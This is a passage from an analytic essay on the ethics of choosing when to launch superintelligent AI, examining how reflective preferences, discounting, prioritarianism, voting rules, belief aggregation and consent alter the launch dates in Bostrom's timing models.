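| Yudkowsky's term | What it measures | How it could arise with Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | Her final answer depends on which expert speaks last |
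| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | She would regret an early launch and would also regret a late one |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to her present self | She would have to live for 300 years to see why she wants 300 more |

Yudkowsky wants the machine to lose confidence in positive instructions much faster than in warnings as distance, muddle and spread increase. A wish that Ruth's present self can't understand might be a reason to stop something, but it is seldom a reason to do something. This rule seems to favour waiting for superintelligence, but Yudkowsky meant it for a machine that can leave people as they are while it works out what they want, whereas people keep dying while they wait for superintelligence.

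Yudkowsky thinks that only a generally intelligent AI could extrapolate what people would want on reflection, so nobody can use his method to decide when to launch the first such AI. A modeller today has to rely on a rough human estimate, which the method was supposed to replace.

### Whether a fully informed adviser is possible

Loeb criticizes full-information theories but grants that a desire often seems to improve when someone learns more. Problems arise when the theory requires someone to know everything. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that people can know some lives properly only by living them, and that one person can't hold them all in mind at once. Part of being Amish, for example, is not having lived any other way. Someone who tries an Amish life after a modern one won't learn what it is like for people who have known nothing else, and if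 she forgets her modern life first, she can no longer compare the two.

Connie Rosati makes a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argues that a person needs a certain temperament to appreciate certain facts, and that no single character could combine all the temperaments required. Even if Ruth's adviser could combine them, the adviser would have changed so much that Ruth might reasonably ask why such a different person's wishes should govern her life. Zhuang (2025) similarly argues that Railton's account either fails to explain why anyone should follow the adviser or assumes what it sets out to explain.

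Sobel also worries that an adviser who knew every possible joy might look at an ordinary human life as we look at life after a severe brain injury, and might even think the actual person better off dead. Even a less extreme version of this view would greatly change the timing models' results. If the adviser thinks a year of Ruth's life now is worth a tenth of a year after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk rises from 44% to 94%, given the death rates of Bostrom's average person and a 3% discount rate. The adviser may have seen something true about how good life could be, but the gamble would be with a life that Ruth herself finds perfectly good.

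These objections are strong against appeals to an adviser who knows everything, but weak against modest corrections. For example, Ron can learn that his medicine doesn't work without having lived every life.

### Welfare economics without true preferences

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid guessing at people's true preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they rank one option above another, roughly, when a person never chooses the second if the first is available, however the choice is framed. If the framing changes which option the person chooses, they leave the two unranked. An analyst may discard choices that people made while misunderstanding the options, as Ron did, but needs evidence of the misunderstanding and can't discard a choice just because they disapprove of it.

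In Bostrom's worked case, Bernheim and Rangel's method gives a partial answer. A thirty-year-old's choices might imply no discounting when a question gives calendar dates, but 3% discounting when it gives the number of years to wait. The best delay is 8.8 years with no discounting and 15.3 years at 3%. On both sets of answers, 8.8 years is better than any shorter delay, and 15.3 years is better than any longer one. The method does not rank the delays between 8.8 and 15.3 years against each other. It also does not rank launching today against never launching, since her highest acceptable risk is 97% on one set of answers and 44% on the other.

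That seems the right result if nothing more can be said about her. Many economists think more can be said, because they assume a consistent set of preferences underlies her inconsistent answers. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). In their view, economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and treat every inconsistency as interference from the shell. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden find no psychological evidence for such an agent.

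In their example, a cafeteria customer chooses cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it is not. Even with complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control, he may feel more like cake when it is in front of him. He has made no mistake in logic, so removing his mistakes won't show which dessert he "really" prefers.

The criticism is persuasive about gamma. How much risk Ruth would accept for more life may depend on whether the odds are described to her in terms of deaths or survivors, and there may be no correct answer. The criticism has little force against correcting beliefs. If her surgeon understated the danger of her operation, she deserved the right figure, and we can see that without imagining a rational agent inside her.

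### Resignation to death, or acceptance of it

Bostrom wrote about resignation to death long before his timing models. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat. After centuries of failed resistance, the kingdom organises itself to supply them. Officials improve the transport of victims, wise men explain that being eaten gives life meaning, and people come to think it childish to complain. When engineers propose a missile that could kill the dragon, moralists object. The missile works, and the king realises how many people would have lived if he had started the project sooner.

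"The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", in which the dragon represents ageing, makes a good case that people can mistake a habit of coping for a considered judgment. But it is a poor guide to risk, because the missile that kills the dragon endangers no one else. Readers persuaded to want a much longer life still can't tell from the story how great a chance of immediate death to accept for it.

Other arguments for accepting death show no sign of sour grapes. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a play about Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir at 42 and has stayed that age for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take more. Williams thinks people have reason to go on living because they have desires that do not depend on already being alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. He argues that if Elina's character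 stays the same, she will eventually have done everything she could care about. If it changes enough to give her new desires, it is unclear why her present self should look forward to that later person's life.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that people do not permanently tire of many pleasures, such as music, food, sex and prayer, if they leave some time between occasions. He seems right about a few hundred years, though Williams may still be right about eternity. The timing models depend only on the claim about a few hundred years, and Makropulos could choose to stop extending her life.

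Williams's argument also changes the numbers less than one might expect. If life is worthwhile for 300 years after a launch and worth nothing after that, the highest acceptable risk without discounting falls from 97% to 85%, and the best delay in the worked case grows from 8.8 to 11.4 years. At a 3% discount rate, neither figure changes noticeably, because years that far away already count for almost nothing.

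A modeller can look for signs of whether a person is resigned to death or has a considered view of it. Resignation should weaken when a treatment becomes real and affordable, and surveys do seem to find much more interest in longer lives when good health is guaranteed. A considered view comes with reasons that still apply when the treatment works. Harsanyi's later paper adds that people may adopt a preference because it seems fashionable or sophisticated, which fits some talk about death rather well. Harsanyi would ignore such preferences even if the person has come to believe in them. A modeller should be equally suspicious when people say they want immortality among friends who all want it.

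### How full the cup has to be

The "full cup" view differs from the older idea that everyone deserves a fair share of years. If people normally lived to 500, a fair share would be 500 years, but on the full cup view a life would still be complete at about seventy. Bostrom thinks adopting this view would make the best timelines significantly longer. A successful launch would be worth less, although it could still improve the quality of life, and young people would have more reason to fear that an early launch might deprive them of the years that matter.

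How much longer the delay is depends on how little a year of life beyond seventy is worth. The table gives the delays for the worked case, using Bostrom's death rates before and after a launch and assuming a thirty-year-old who doesn't discount the future.

| Value of a year after seventy, compared with one before | Highest acceptable risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 18 years |
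| One hundredth | 52% | 14 years |
| One tenth | 85% | 10 years |
| The same | 97% | 8.8 years |

Valuing later years less has a large effect only if they are worth nothing, in which case waiting eighteen years is barely better than never launching. If they are worth even a tenth as much as earlier years, the best delay grows by little more than a year, because 1,400 years contain so many of them.

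Because Ruth is already seventy, the partial versions reduce the value of the fifteen years she could lose and the 1,400 she could gain by the same proportion, so her threshold stays at 98.9%. If years after seventy are worth nothing, her own prospects give her no reason to prefer any date. A modeller therefore can't use the full cup view to explain why an old woman would be cautious for her own sake.

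Bostrom challenges the full cup view by asking whether people restored to youth wouldn't prefer to be like children again, with more life ahead of them than behind them. Someone who shares Williams's concerns could answer that she has already been a child and liked it because it was new.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised a test for status quo bias, the tendency to favour something merely because it is how things are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they consider someone who thinks it would be bad to raise a quantity such as human intelligence, and ask whether lowering it would be good. If the person thinks that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. If they cannot, status quo bias is a likely cause of their view.

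Suppose we apply the test to someone who thinks it would be bad to live to 150. She surely doesn't think it would be better for people to die at fifty, so she needs to explain why the best lifespan is so close to the one she expects. She might reply that careers, marriages and pensions suit lives of about eighty years. Bostrom and Ord accept that the disruption caused by a change can justify leaving things alone. But this disruption would occur mainly in the first few decades, and people changed all three institutions as life expectancy rose during the last century.

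A second version of the test deals with such drawbacks. Suppose a new virus makes people age faster, so that they would die at fifty, and doctors find a permanent treatment that restores the normal lifespan. Hardly anyone would object to it. Years later the virus dies out, and people who have had the treatment can now expect to live to 130. If someone who objects to longer lives would not want the doctors to undo the treatment, their objection was not to a life of 130 years as such.

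Survey answers suggest that status quo bias only partly explains how long people say they want to live. The median American in Pew's 2013 poll wanted to live about eleven years longer than life expectancy, which isn't quite a preference for the status quo. Respondents may have been thinking of the healthiest old person they knew.

The same method can test the gamble as well as the prize. In this version, everyone already expects to live another 1,400 years, and astronomers announce a 21% chance that a comet will kill everybody tomorrow. The government can remove the danger, but only by a process that cuts everyone's remaining life to 40 years. Someone who would launch AI only if the risk were 20% or lower should accept the 40 years, because she faces the same two prospects, but it is hard to believe that many people would.

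If she would keep the long life and risk the comet, her caution about AI depends at least partly on which life she started with. The test doesn't show which answer to keep. She might decide she had been too timid about AI or too reckless about the comet. There may also be a real difference between losing centuries she has planned for and never getting them, in which case she could reasonably keep both answers.

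### Whether impatience survives

Removing the discount rate changes the models more than any other correction. The table compares a 3% rate with no discounting, using the delays from the worked case.

| Other assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, at 3% and at zero | Best delay, at 3% and at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Life after the launch no better | 44%, 97% | 15.3 years, 8.8 years |
| Life after the launch twice as good | 72%, 99% | 5.7 years, 8.5 years |
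| Twice as good, with a gamma of 0.26 | 61%, 96% | 9.1 years, 12.6 years |

A patient person will accept a greater risk if the alternative is never to launch. But if life after launch is twice as good, she is also more willing to wait for it, because she doesn't mind the better years starting later. So someone who decides on reflection that she should not be impatient knows which risks to accept over never launching, but still doesn't know whether to launch sooner.

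Many philosophers have thought it irrational to care less about a year of one's own life just because it comes later. In *The economic uses of utilitarianism*, the economist Mirrlees allows that people may not know what is good for them here, and mentions the claim that many give too little weight to future experiences. Harsanyi's definition does not rule out caring less about later years, because a person could know every fact, reason perfectly, and still care more about this decade than the next.

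On Brandt's account, what people would want on reflection is a question about psychology. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* imagines a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds sixty too distant to worry about. If he pictured that fear vividly enough, he might lose his desire to smoke. Brandt's procedure should reduce his impatience to the extent that he is impatient because the future seems faint. Nobody knows how much it would reduce impatience about a year in the twenty-fourth century.

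Derek Parfit gave the best defence of discounting one's own future to some degree in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought a person might reasonably care less about her distant future if few memories, intentions and traits connected her to the person she would then be. On this view, the discount depends on time only because people change over time. It would be lower for someone whose character stayed much the same, and might be high over a life of centuries.

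Even so, a constant 3% discount rate is hard to accept over the periods in the models. At that rate, a year of life 200 years away is worth about one four-hundredth of a year now, so a person should accept 400 days of migraine then to avoid one day of it today. Few people would endorse that on reflection, unless they believed that the person having the migraines would no longer be them. At 1%, they would accept only about seven days. With equal quality, the highest acceptable risk would be 69% at a 1% rate, compared with 44% at 3%.

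The swimmer's impatience is less likely to survive reflection, because it defeats his own plans. Bostrom worries that it could also delay the launch. When the date arrives, people might think "not today", choose a new date and then postpone again. He expects competition to prevent this, but perhaps not if one company or an international body controlled the decision. If people did keep postponing, they would on reflection want an earlier launch than their behaviour suggested.

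He adds a version that reflection can't fix, in which the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and so always prefer to wait a few decades. By the time those decades have passed, others have replaced them and have the same reason to delay. The launch never happens, even though no individual has been inconsistent.

### Choosing centuries that nobody has lived

Nobody has lived for 300 years, so perhaps nobody can say what it would be worth. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses this kind of problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her example, a person is offered the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all accepted, and they tell her that it is wonderful but that a human can't understand what it is like. An experience of this kind teaches a person things she couldn't learn any other way, and it may also change what she cares about. Paul argues that she therefore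 can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how good it would be for her.

The vampires' enthusiasm is weak evidence, since becoming vampires may have made them like being vampires. The same doubt applies to a 500-year-old who is glad to be alive. In his later paper, Harsanyi suggests avoiding this problem by judging a life by a person's present informed preferences, rather than her past or future ones. But then the judgment depends on Ruth as she is now, and she has no idea what her fifth century of life would be like.

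Unlike becoming a vampire, living a long life happens one year at a time. Ruth knows what a healthy year is like, and at eighty she could decide whether she wanted to see ninety. If she were free to stop, she could value a successful launch by counting only the years she can imagine and treating the rest as a bonus of unknown size. Someone who expects 40 more years without AI, and can imagine 80 healthy ones, would then accept a risk of up to 50%, counting every year equally. The highest risk they would accept could be greater, because this calculation leaves out the bonus years.

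The method works only if people are really free to stop, and the world may press them to continue or make stopping difficult. The years would also arrive gradually, while Ruth would have to accept the whole chance of catastrophe on the day of the launch, before she found out whether the later centuries were worth it. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That may be a sensible question for Ruth, but curiosity is an odd reason to risk everyone else's life, and answering the question does not produce a number.

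### Which way the corrections push

| What reflection might correct | Highest acceptable risk | Launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting frailty when medicine would restore youth | Higher | Earlier |
| Resignation or status quo bias about lifespan | Higher | Earlier |
| Putting off a launch each time the date arrives | Unchanged | Earlier |
| Underestimating the danger of a launch | Unchanged | Later |
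| Expecting more from medicine than it can deliver | Lower | Later |
| Discounting one's own future at 3% | Higher | Earlier if later life is no better, later if it is twice as good |
| Answers that change with the framing | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Ignorance of what a life of centuries is like | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The corrections that favour an earlier launch mostly concern how much people want longer lives, while those that favour a later one mostly concern beliefs. This is partly because philosophers have paid far more attention to why people might want too little life, which Bostrom has studied for decades, than to why they might want too much. Brandt's procedure could in principle reveal that people's terror of death shrinks on reflection, which would favour a later launch.

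### Whose values do the correcting

The obvious objection is that a modeller can use "reflection" to get the answer he wanted. A modeller who looks forward to living for centuries can dismiss Ruth's contentment as resignation and enter 1,400 years on her behalf. One who fears AI can dismiss her interest in new cures as impatience and favour delay. Both would sincerely believe they were following her deeper preferences, and if Ruth protested, they could dismiss her protest in the same way.

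The danger is real, because nobody observes these preferences and Harsanyi describes them as theoretical constructs. But this does not mean a modeller should leave every answer as it is. A pollster also influences the result by asking about deaths instead of survivors, so a modeller who takes the first answer lets the pollster's wording determine the result.

Yudkowsky gives the best reply when he warns against interfering with people for their own good. He says that a person helping a friend should not go further than the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. A modeller could follow this rule by listing the corrections before seeing what date they produce, and by looking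 as hard for errors that favour haste as for errors that favour delay. The modeller would then explain each correction to the people concerned and drop any that they reject.

He makes an exception for a genie that explains why Fred's wish is fatal and then grants it anyway when Fred tells it to be quiet. Launching superintelligence is closer to granting such a wish than to advising a friend, so a modeller may refuse to count a demand for haste from someone who won't look at the evidence of danger. But a demand for delay can also rest on a mistake, and people die during a delay as well. The exception is a reason to check facts more strictly when lives depend on them, whether they support an earlier or a later launch.

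Using reflective preferences does not allow the modeller to overrule what Ruth values once she has the facts. If she understands that the medicine would make her young again, has considered that she may be content with less only because more seemed impossible, and still wants to live only to ninety, the modeller should enter ninety as her preferred lifespan.

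## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Even if a modeller knows exactly what Ruth and her granddaughter each want, the two may want different launch dates, and there can be only one. Bostrom's basic formula avoids this problem by treating everyone as an average person with 40 years left to live.

### Three groups and one date

In the worked case, the catastrophe probability is 50% today and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The population has three groups of equal size. The old are about 75 and can expect 10 more years without AI, the middle-aged are about 40 and can expect 40, and the young are about 20 and can expect 60. A forty-year-old with a serious illness and ten years left belongs with the old. The timing formula gives an immediate launch for the old and delays of 8.8 years for the middle-aged and 14.7 years for the young. The table shows how many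 more years each group can expect.

| Launch date | Old | Middle-aged | Young | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| In 1.6 years | 645 | 727 | 737 | 703 |
| In 8.8 years | 402 | 774 | 832 | 669 |
| In 14.7 years | 253 | 753 | 851 | 619 |

A modeller who adds up everyone's life-years would launch in 1.6 years. At first, each year of delay reduces an old person's life expectancy by about 33 years, but raises a middle-aged person's by about 19 and a young person's by about 25. A short wait therefore increases the total, though the average gain is only three years.

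A delay of 8.8 years would win a majority vote. As the delay lengthens, each person's expected life-years rise to a single peak and then fall, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that in such cases the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a two-way vote. But this delay lowers the average from 700 years to 669. The old lose 298 years each, far more than the others gain, but every vote counts equally. Whether voting and adding up life-years conflict depends on how many people are old. If the old made up a tenth of the population and the other groups shared the rest equally, adding up life-years would give a delay of 8.9 years, almost the same as the vote.

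A unanimity rule needs a default date. If the law set the launch for 20 years from now, everyone would agree to bring it forward to 14.7 years from now, and the young would block anything earlier. If the law set it for today, the old would block any delay. All three groups prefer a launch today to no launch, so a unanimity rule with "never" as the default would allow a launch. But under that rule, a single person who wanted AI never to arrive could block it.

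A modeller can also give some people's years extra weight. If a year of life for an old person counts at least 1.35 times as much as a year for anyone else, launching today is best. If a year for a young person counts double, the best delay is 4.7 years.

### Illness, poverty and impatience

Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He says the same of people with high discount rates, although in his models a high discount rate favours an earlier launch only if life after the launch is much better than life now.

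Poverty alone also has little effect on the best delay in the worked case. Suppose that a launch would make life twice as good for one person and four times as good for another, whose present life is half as good. If both have 40 years left and neither discounts the future, their best delays are 8.5 and 8.4 years, because both have so many years to gain that the quality of the next few hardly matters. At a discount rate of 3%, the delays are 5.7 and 2.3 years. So if the poor should prefer an earlier launch, it is mainly because people discount the future, or because the poor can expect to die sooner.

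### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom thinks prioritarian weighting, which counts a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off, shortens the best delay. The worse off have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain, and the old and the sick are less able to wait for better odds. He considers the objection that poor people might have more years left than rich people because poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in average remaining years among people now alive is much smaller, but people in the richest countries still have more years left.

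It is harder to say which age groups are worse off. Bostrom considers four measures.

| Measure of how well off someone is | Who is worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years left to live | The old | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
| Total length of life | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Years lived up to about seventy (the "full cup" view) | The young | Later |

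Bostrom rejects years already lived as a measure. Suppose a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at thirty, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to fifty. The ten-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. Total length of life explains why their claims are equal, and Bostrom finds it more plausible. He also rejects the full cup view, leaving two measures that mostly favour speed.

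But the number of years left to live fails a similar test. Suppose an eighty-year-old and a twenty-year-old each have five years left, and the only available dose of a drug would give either of them ten more. Most people would treat the twenty-year-old, although both have the same time left.

Total length of life handles this case well but gives little support for haste. In the three groups above, the old will die at about 85 on average and the others at about 80, so the old are slightly better off. Bostrom reaches the opposite result for rich countries because he assumes that medicine keeps improving without advanced AI, which gives people now aged about 80 the shortest total lives. This is plausible, but a difference of a few years out of eighty justifies only a small extra weight. The difference would be much larger if people expected ordinary medicine to extend life to 200 within a few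 decades, because those who would die just before the breakthrough would be far worse off than everyone else.

Bostrom judges who is worse off by how people would fare without AI. A prioritarian could instead judge by how they fare under each plan, and a launch today gives all three groups the same 700 expected years. One way to give priority to people with fewer expected further years is to take the square root of each person's number, which shortens the best delay only from 1.6 years to 1.3. Taking the square root of each person's actual lifespan instead lengthens the best delay to 2.9 years. The shortest lifespans in that calculation are those of young people killed at about twenty by a failed launch, so extra concern for them favours waiting. The prioritarian case for speed is therefore strong only if a modeller sets everyone's weight by their prospects without AI.

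Bostrom also distinguishes giving priority to the worse off from the diminishing value of extra life. A hundred dollars may do a poor person more good than a rich one, and a prioritarian would favour the poor person even if it did both people equal good. A modeller can include both reasons, but should check that the survey answers used to set gamma don't already reflect some priority for the worse off.

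### Adding up willingness to pay

Economists often compare policies by adding up what people would pay for them. Suppose a woman who earns $100,000 a year would pay $5,000 to delay the launch by a year, and twenty people who earn $2,000 a year would each pay $200 to prevent the delay. The delay wins by $5,000 to $4,000, although each of the twenty would give up a tenth of their income and the woman a twentieth of hers.

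The delay passes the method's test whether or not she pays the twenty people anything, and no payment can compensate somebody who has died in the meantime. The usual defence, that she could pay the twenty $4,500 in total and everybody would be better off, would be a good reply if she were actually going to pay.

The value of a statistical life raises the same problem, because it increases with income. The US Department of Transportation avoids this within America by using one figure for everyone. Another solution is to give a dollar more weight when it comes from someone poorer. If the weight is one divided by income, which corresponds to a gamma of 1 for consumption, the twenty people outweigh the woman by forty to one. A higher gamma would make the ratio larger, so the correction depends on a number that people's choices do not determine.

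It isn't clear whether the rich would pay for an earlier or a later launch. They may be cautious because they have comfortable lives to lose, or want to hurry because in many countries they are older than average. Either way, their wealth would give them more influence than their numbers justify.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Harsanyi gave a more principled argument for adding up people's utilities in a 1955 paper. His theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which means we can attach a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. It assumes that society also ranks gambles by expected utility, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that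 doesn't affect the ranking.

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The last assumption means that *W* can depend only on the individual utilities. For each person, the utility of a coin flip between two outcomes is halfway between the utilities of those outcomes. The same must be true of society's utility, and only a weighted sum of the individual utilities has this property for all possible gambles. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, the weights can all be positive.

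The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the choice of weights can change which date is best. Take three possible dates from the table: today, in 8.8 years and in 14.7 years. If a year of life counts equally for everyone, today is best. A modeller could instead score each person's favourite date 1, their least favourite 0, and the remaining date in proportion. The totals for one person from each group are then 1 for today, 2.2 for 8.8 years and 1.7 for 14.7 years, so 8.8 years is best. Both methods fit the theorem, but the first gives more influence to people with more years at stake, while the second gives everyone an equal range of influence.

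Another objection, from Amartya Sen, is that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles and need not measure how well their lives go. Ruth might refuse a gamble that her granddaughter would accept because they feel differently about risk, even if both would benefit equally from another century of life. A weighted sum of these utilities is therefore not necessarily a sum of welfare.

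Prioritarians have to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions. If everyone alive were middle-aged and counted every year equally, they would all choose a delay of 8.8 years, but the prioritarian version that takes the square root of each actual life would make them wait slightly longer. A modeller who uses that version has to override a preference everybody shares, which seems hard to justify when those same people bear the risks.

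### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Ballots usually show which option people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this limits what any voting rule can do. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also satisfy the following conditions:

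- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The three voters below show how majority voting fails.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who wants new treatments soon | Now | In ten years | Never |
| Her granddaughter, who wants more safety work | In ten years | Never | Now |
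| A sick neighbour, who dislikes AI but would want its medicine if it came anyway | Never | Now | In ten years |

Two of the three people prefer a launch now to one in ten years, two prefer a launch in ten years to no launch, and two prefer no launch to one now. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer a different one. The result may depend on which pair of options they vote on first.

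Such cycles can't happen if people care only about their own life-years as the timing formula counts them. Never launching is equivalent to an endless delay, so each person has a favourite date and likes other dates less the further they are from it in either direction. The neighbour doesn't fit this pattern, because she ranks the ten-year delay below both extremes. Cycles can also return if people vote on both a date and which country will control the system, even when everyone's views about each question are simple.

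Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it does not rule out every fair way to combine preferences. Suppose a modeller knows that an old person loses 298 expected years from the 8.8-year delay and a middle-aged person gains 74. If she is willing to treat a year of life as equally valuable to both, she can compare the sizes of the loss and the gain, which rankings leave out.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

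People who all ask for the same delay may agree only because their different beliefs happen to offset their different interests. Suppose Ruth has fifteen years left to live and her granddaughter has sixty. Both ask for a delay of 8.8 years, and both think safety work removes 5% of the risk each year. According to the timing formula, this delay is best for Ruth if she thinks the probability of catastrophe today is 88%, and for her granddaughter if she thinks it is 37%. If they both accepted the average of their estimates, about 62%, Ruth would want to wait two years and her granddaughter nineteen.

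The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In Ruth's family it does little harm, since 8.8 years is a reasonable compromise between two and nineteen. But it can lead everyone to support a plan that is bad for them on average.

Suppose that two countries of equal size are deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. A treaty to go slowly would give everyone 150 more years of life on average. If they race, people in the winning country will get 200 years and people in the losing one 40. Citizens of each country are 90% sure that theirs would win, so they expect 184 years from a race and prefer it to the treaty. But the two countries can't both be 90% likely to win, and whichever one wins, a race gives the two populations an average of only 120 years.

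Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler give the similar example of two men who agree to a duel because each expects to win. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), they require society to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. Under this weaker condition, society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Mongin had shown that when people disagree about both facts and values, a society that respects every unanimous preference can generally maximise expected utility only by adopting one person's views.

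The two sets of weights can differ. A modeller could give Ruth's values as much weight as an AI researcher's and still rely more on the researcher's estimate of the risk. This seems right, because expertise in testing AI systems doesn't make someone's life more important. But the modeller then needs a way to choose experts, and many of those who know the most about advanced AI work for companies that profit from it.

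The modeller should also average people's forecasts for each date instead of averaging the inputs to the formula. Suppose one expert thinks the risk is 80% and halves every year, and another thinks it is 20% and will never fall. Averaging the inputs gives a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a quarter each year, reaching 3% after ten years. But the average of their forecasts for that date is 10%.

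### Whether a launch needs consent

In the surgery analogy, the patient can refuse, but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump his car over a bridge that is starting to open, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, in Häggström's view, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

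Häggström asks for democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where the risk from AI is a central issue. He does not think that medical consent can simply be extended to AI, because if everybody had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead. But he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that it would be wrong to call anything weaker informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". In his later response to Bostrom's paper, Häggström asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

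Bostrom had told Jan Kulveit that an analysis doesn't have to settle who decides. He added that the timing of AI will probably result from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the main question may be how different groups should try to influence those processes.

The surgery analogy is a good defence of doing the calculations, but it supports Häggström's demand for consent more than it supports a launch that scores well in a model. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if she will die without the operation, and a patient who wants an operation can't choose it for her neighbours.

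Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as an old man who votes against a pause and dies during it. In ordinary morality, exposing someone to a new danger is usually worse than failing to remove an old one, so consent matters more for a launch than for a delay. The distinction is less clear if a government forbids companies to develop treatments they would otherwise have produced, because the government is actively preventing people from getting help.

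The launch date depends heavily on the share of people who must consent. Suppose the launch goes ahead as soon as the required share of people in the three groups wants it. A simple majority would want it after 8.8 years. A two-thirds rule would delay it until 14.7 years. The old and the middle-aged would both want the launch at 8.8 years, but so many of the old would have died by then that the two groups would make up only 58% of the survivors.

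People who consent to one launch might not be consenting to the next. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2% from continued AI development. Häggström warns that if companies applied that limit to each new model separately, extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases. At exactly 2% per release, it would take 35 releases to reach that point.

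### Whether each population would postpone the launch

People who choose a date for themselves may leave the final decision to a different population. By then some of them will have died and others will have been born, and the new population could choose a later date. In the simplest model, this need not lead to endless delay. Bostrom's formula implies that launching is best once the catastrophe probability has fallen to

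(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and *r* is the rate of safety progress. For people with 40 years left, this is 31.8% in the worked case. The calendar date does not appear in the expression, so if the people alive in 8.8 years have the same death rate as today's average person, they will use the same limit and launch. Even if everyone in charge always has 60 years left, the risk falls to their limit of 23.5% after 14.7 years. So the succession of healthy decision-makers that Bostrom worries about would still launch eventually, as long as the risk keeps falling.

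Safety progress might stop, however. If people recognised this, they would gain nothing by waiting, and the formula would recommend launching immediately at any risk below 97%. But if the risk stayed at 50% and each year's planners believed it was about to start falling by 5% a year, they would choose each year to wait another 8.8 years and would never launch. They would be mistaken about the facts, and could avoid this by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

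Falling death rates can have the same result even if planners make no mistake about safety. If medicine halved the death rate every thirty years without advanced AI, planners who reran the formula with the latest rate would launch after about 13 years. If it halved the rate every ten years, their risk limit would fall faster than the risk, and they would never launch. This would not be a tragedy, because after about fifty years people could expect to live for 1,400 years anyway. In a richer model, Bostrom finds that launching eventually could be best even if nobody died any more, provided that life after launch was much better, people discounted the future and safety kept improving.

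With any risk aversion (a gamma above zero), launching immediately is never optimal in Bostrom's main model, because the model leaves out the years people have already lived. With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and a gamma of 0.26, the best delay in the worked case shrinks from 9.1 years at a risk of 50% to less than a month at 20% and about a quarter of an hour at 5%. People who kept rerunning the model and took each result literally would therefore postpone for ever.

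They could agree to launch once the recommended wait fell below a month. They would then launch after nearly eighteen years, about twice as long as the first population intended. Counting past years as well would prevent the problem.

### A moral parliament

A modeller who combines different people's preferences may also be unsure which standard is right, and give some credence to adding up life-years, some to preventing extinction and some to requiring consent. On LessWrong, Bostrom suggested that the person-affecting view might be "a caucus in a ‘moral parliament’". In a moral parliament, an idea he had developed earlier with Toby Ord, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the modeller thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and then vote.

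Suppose 60 delegates want to maximise the life-years of living people and 40 want to minimise the risk of extinction. The 60 could win every vote in an ordinary parliament and ignore the other 40. In Bostrom's version, delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives the majority a reason to compromise.

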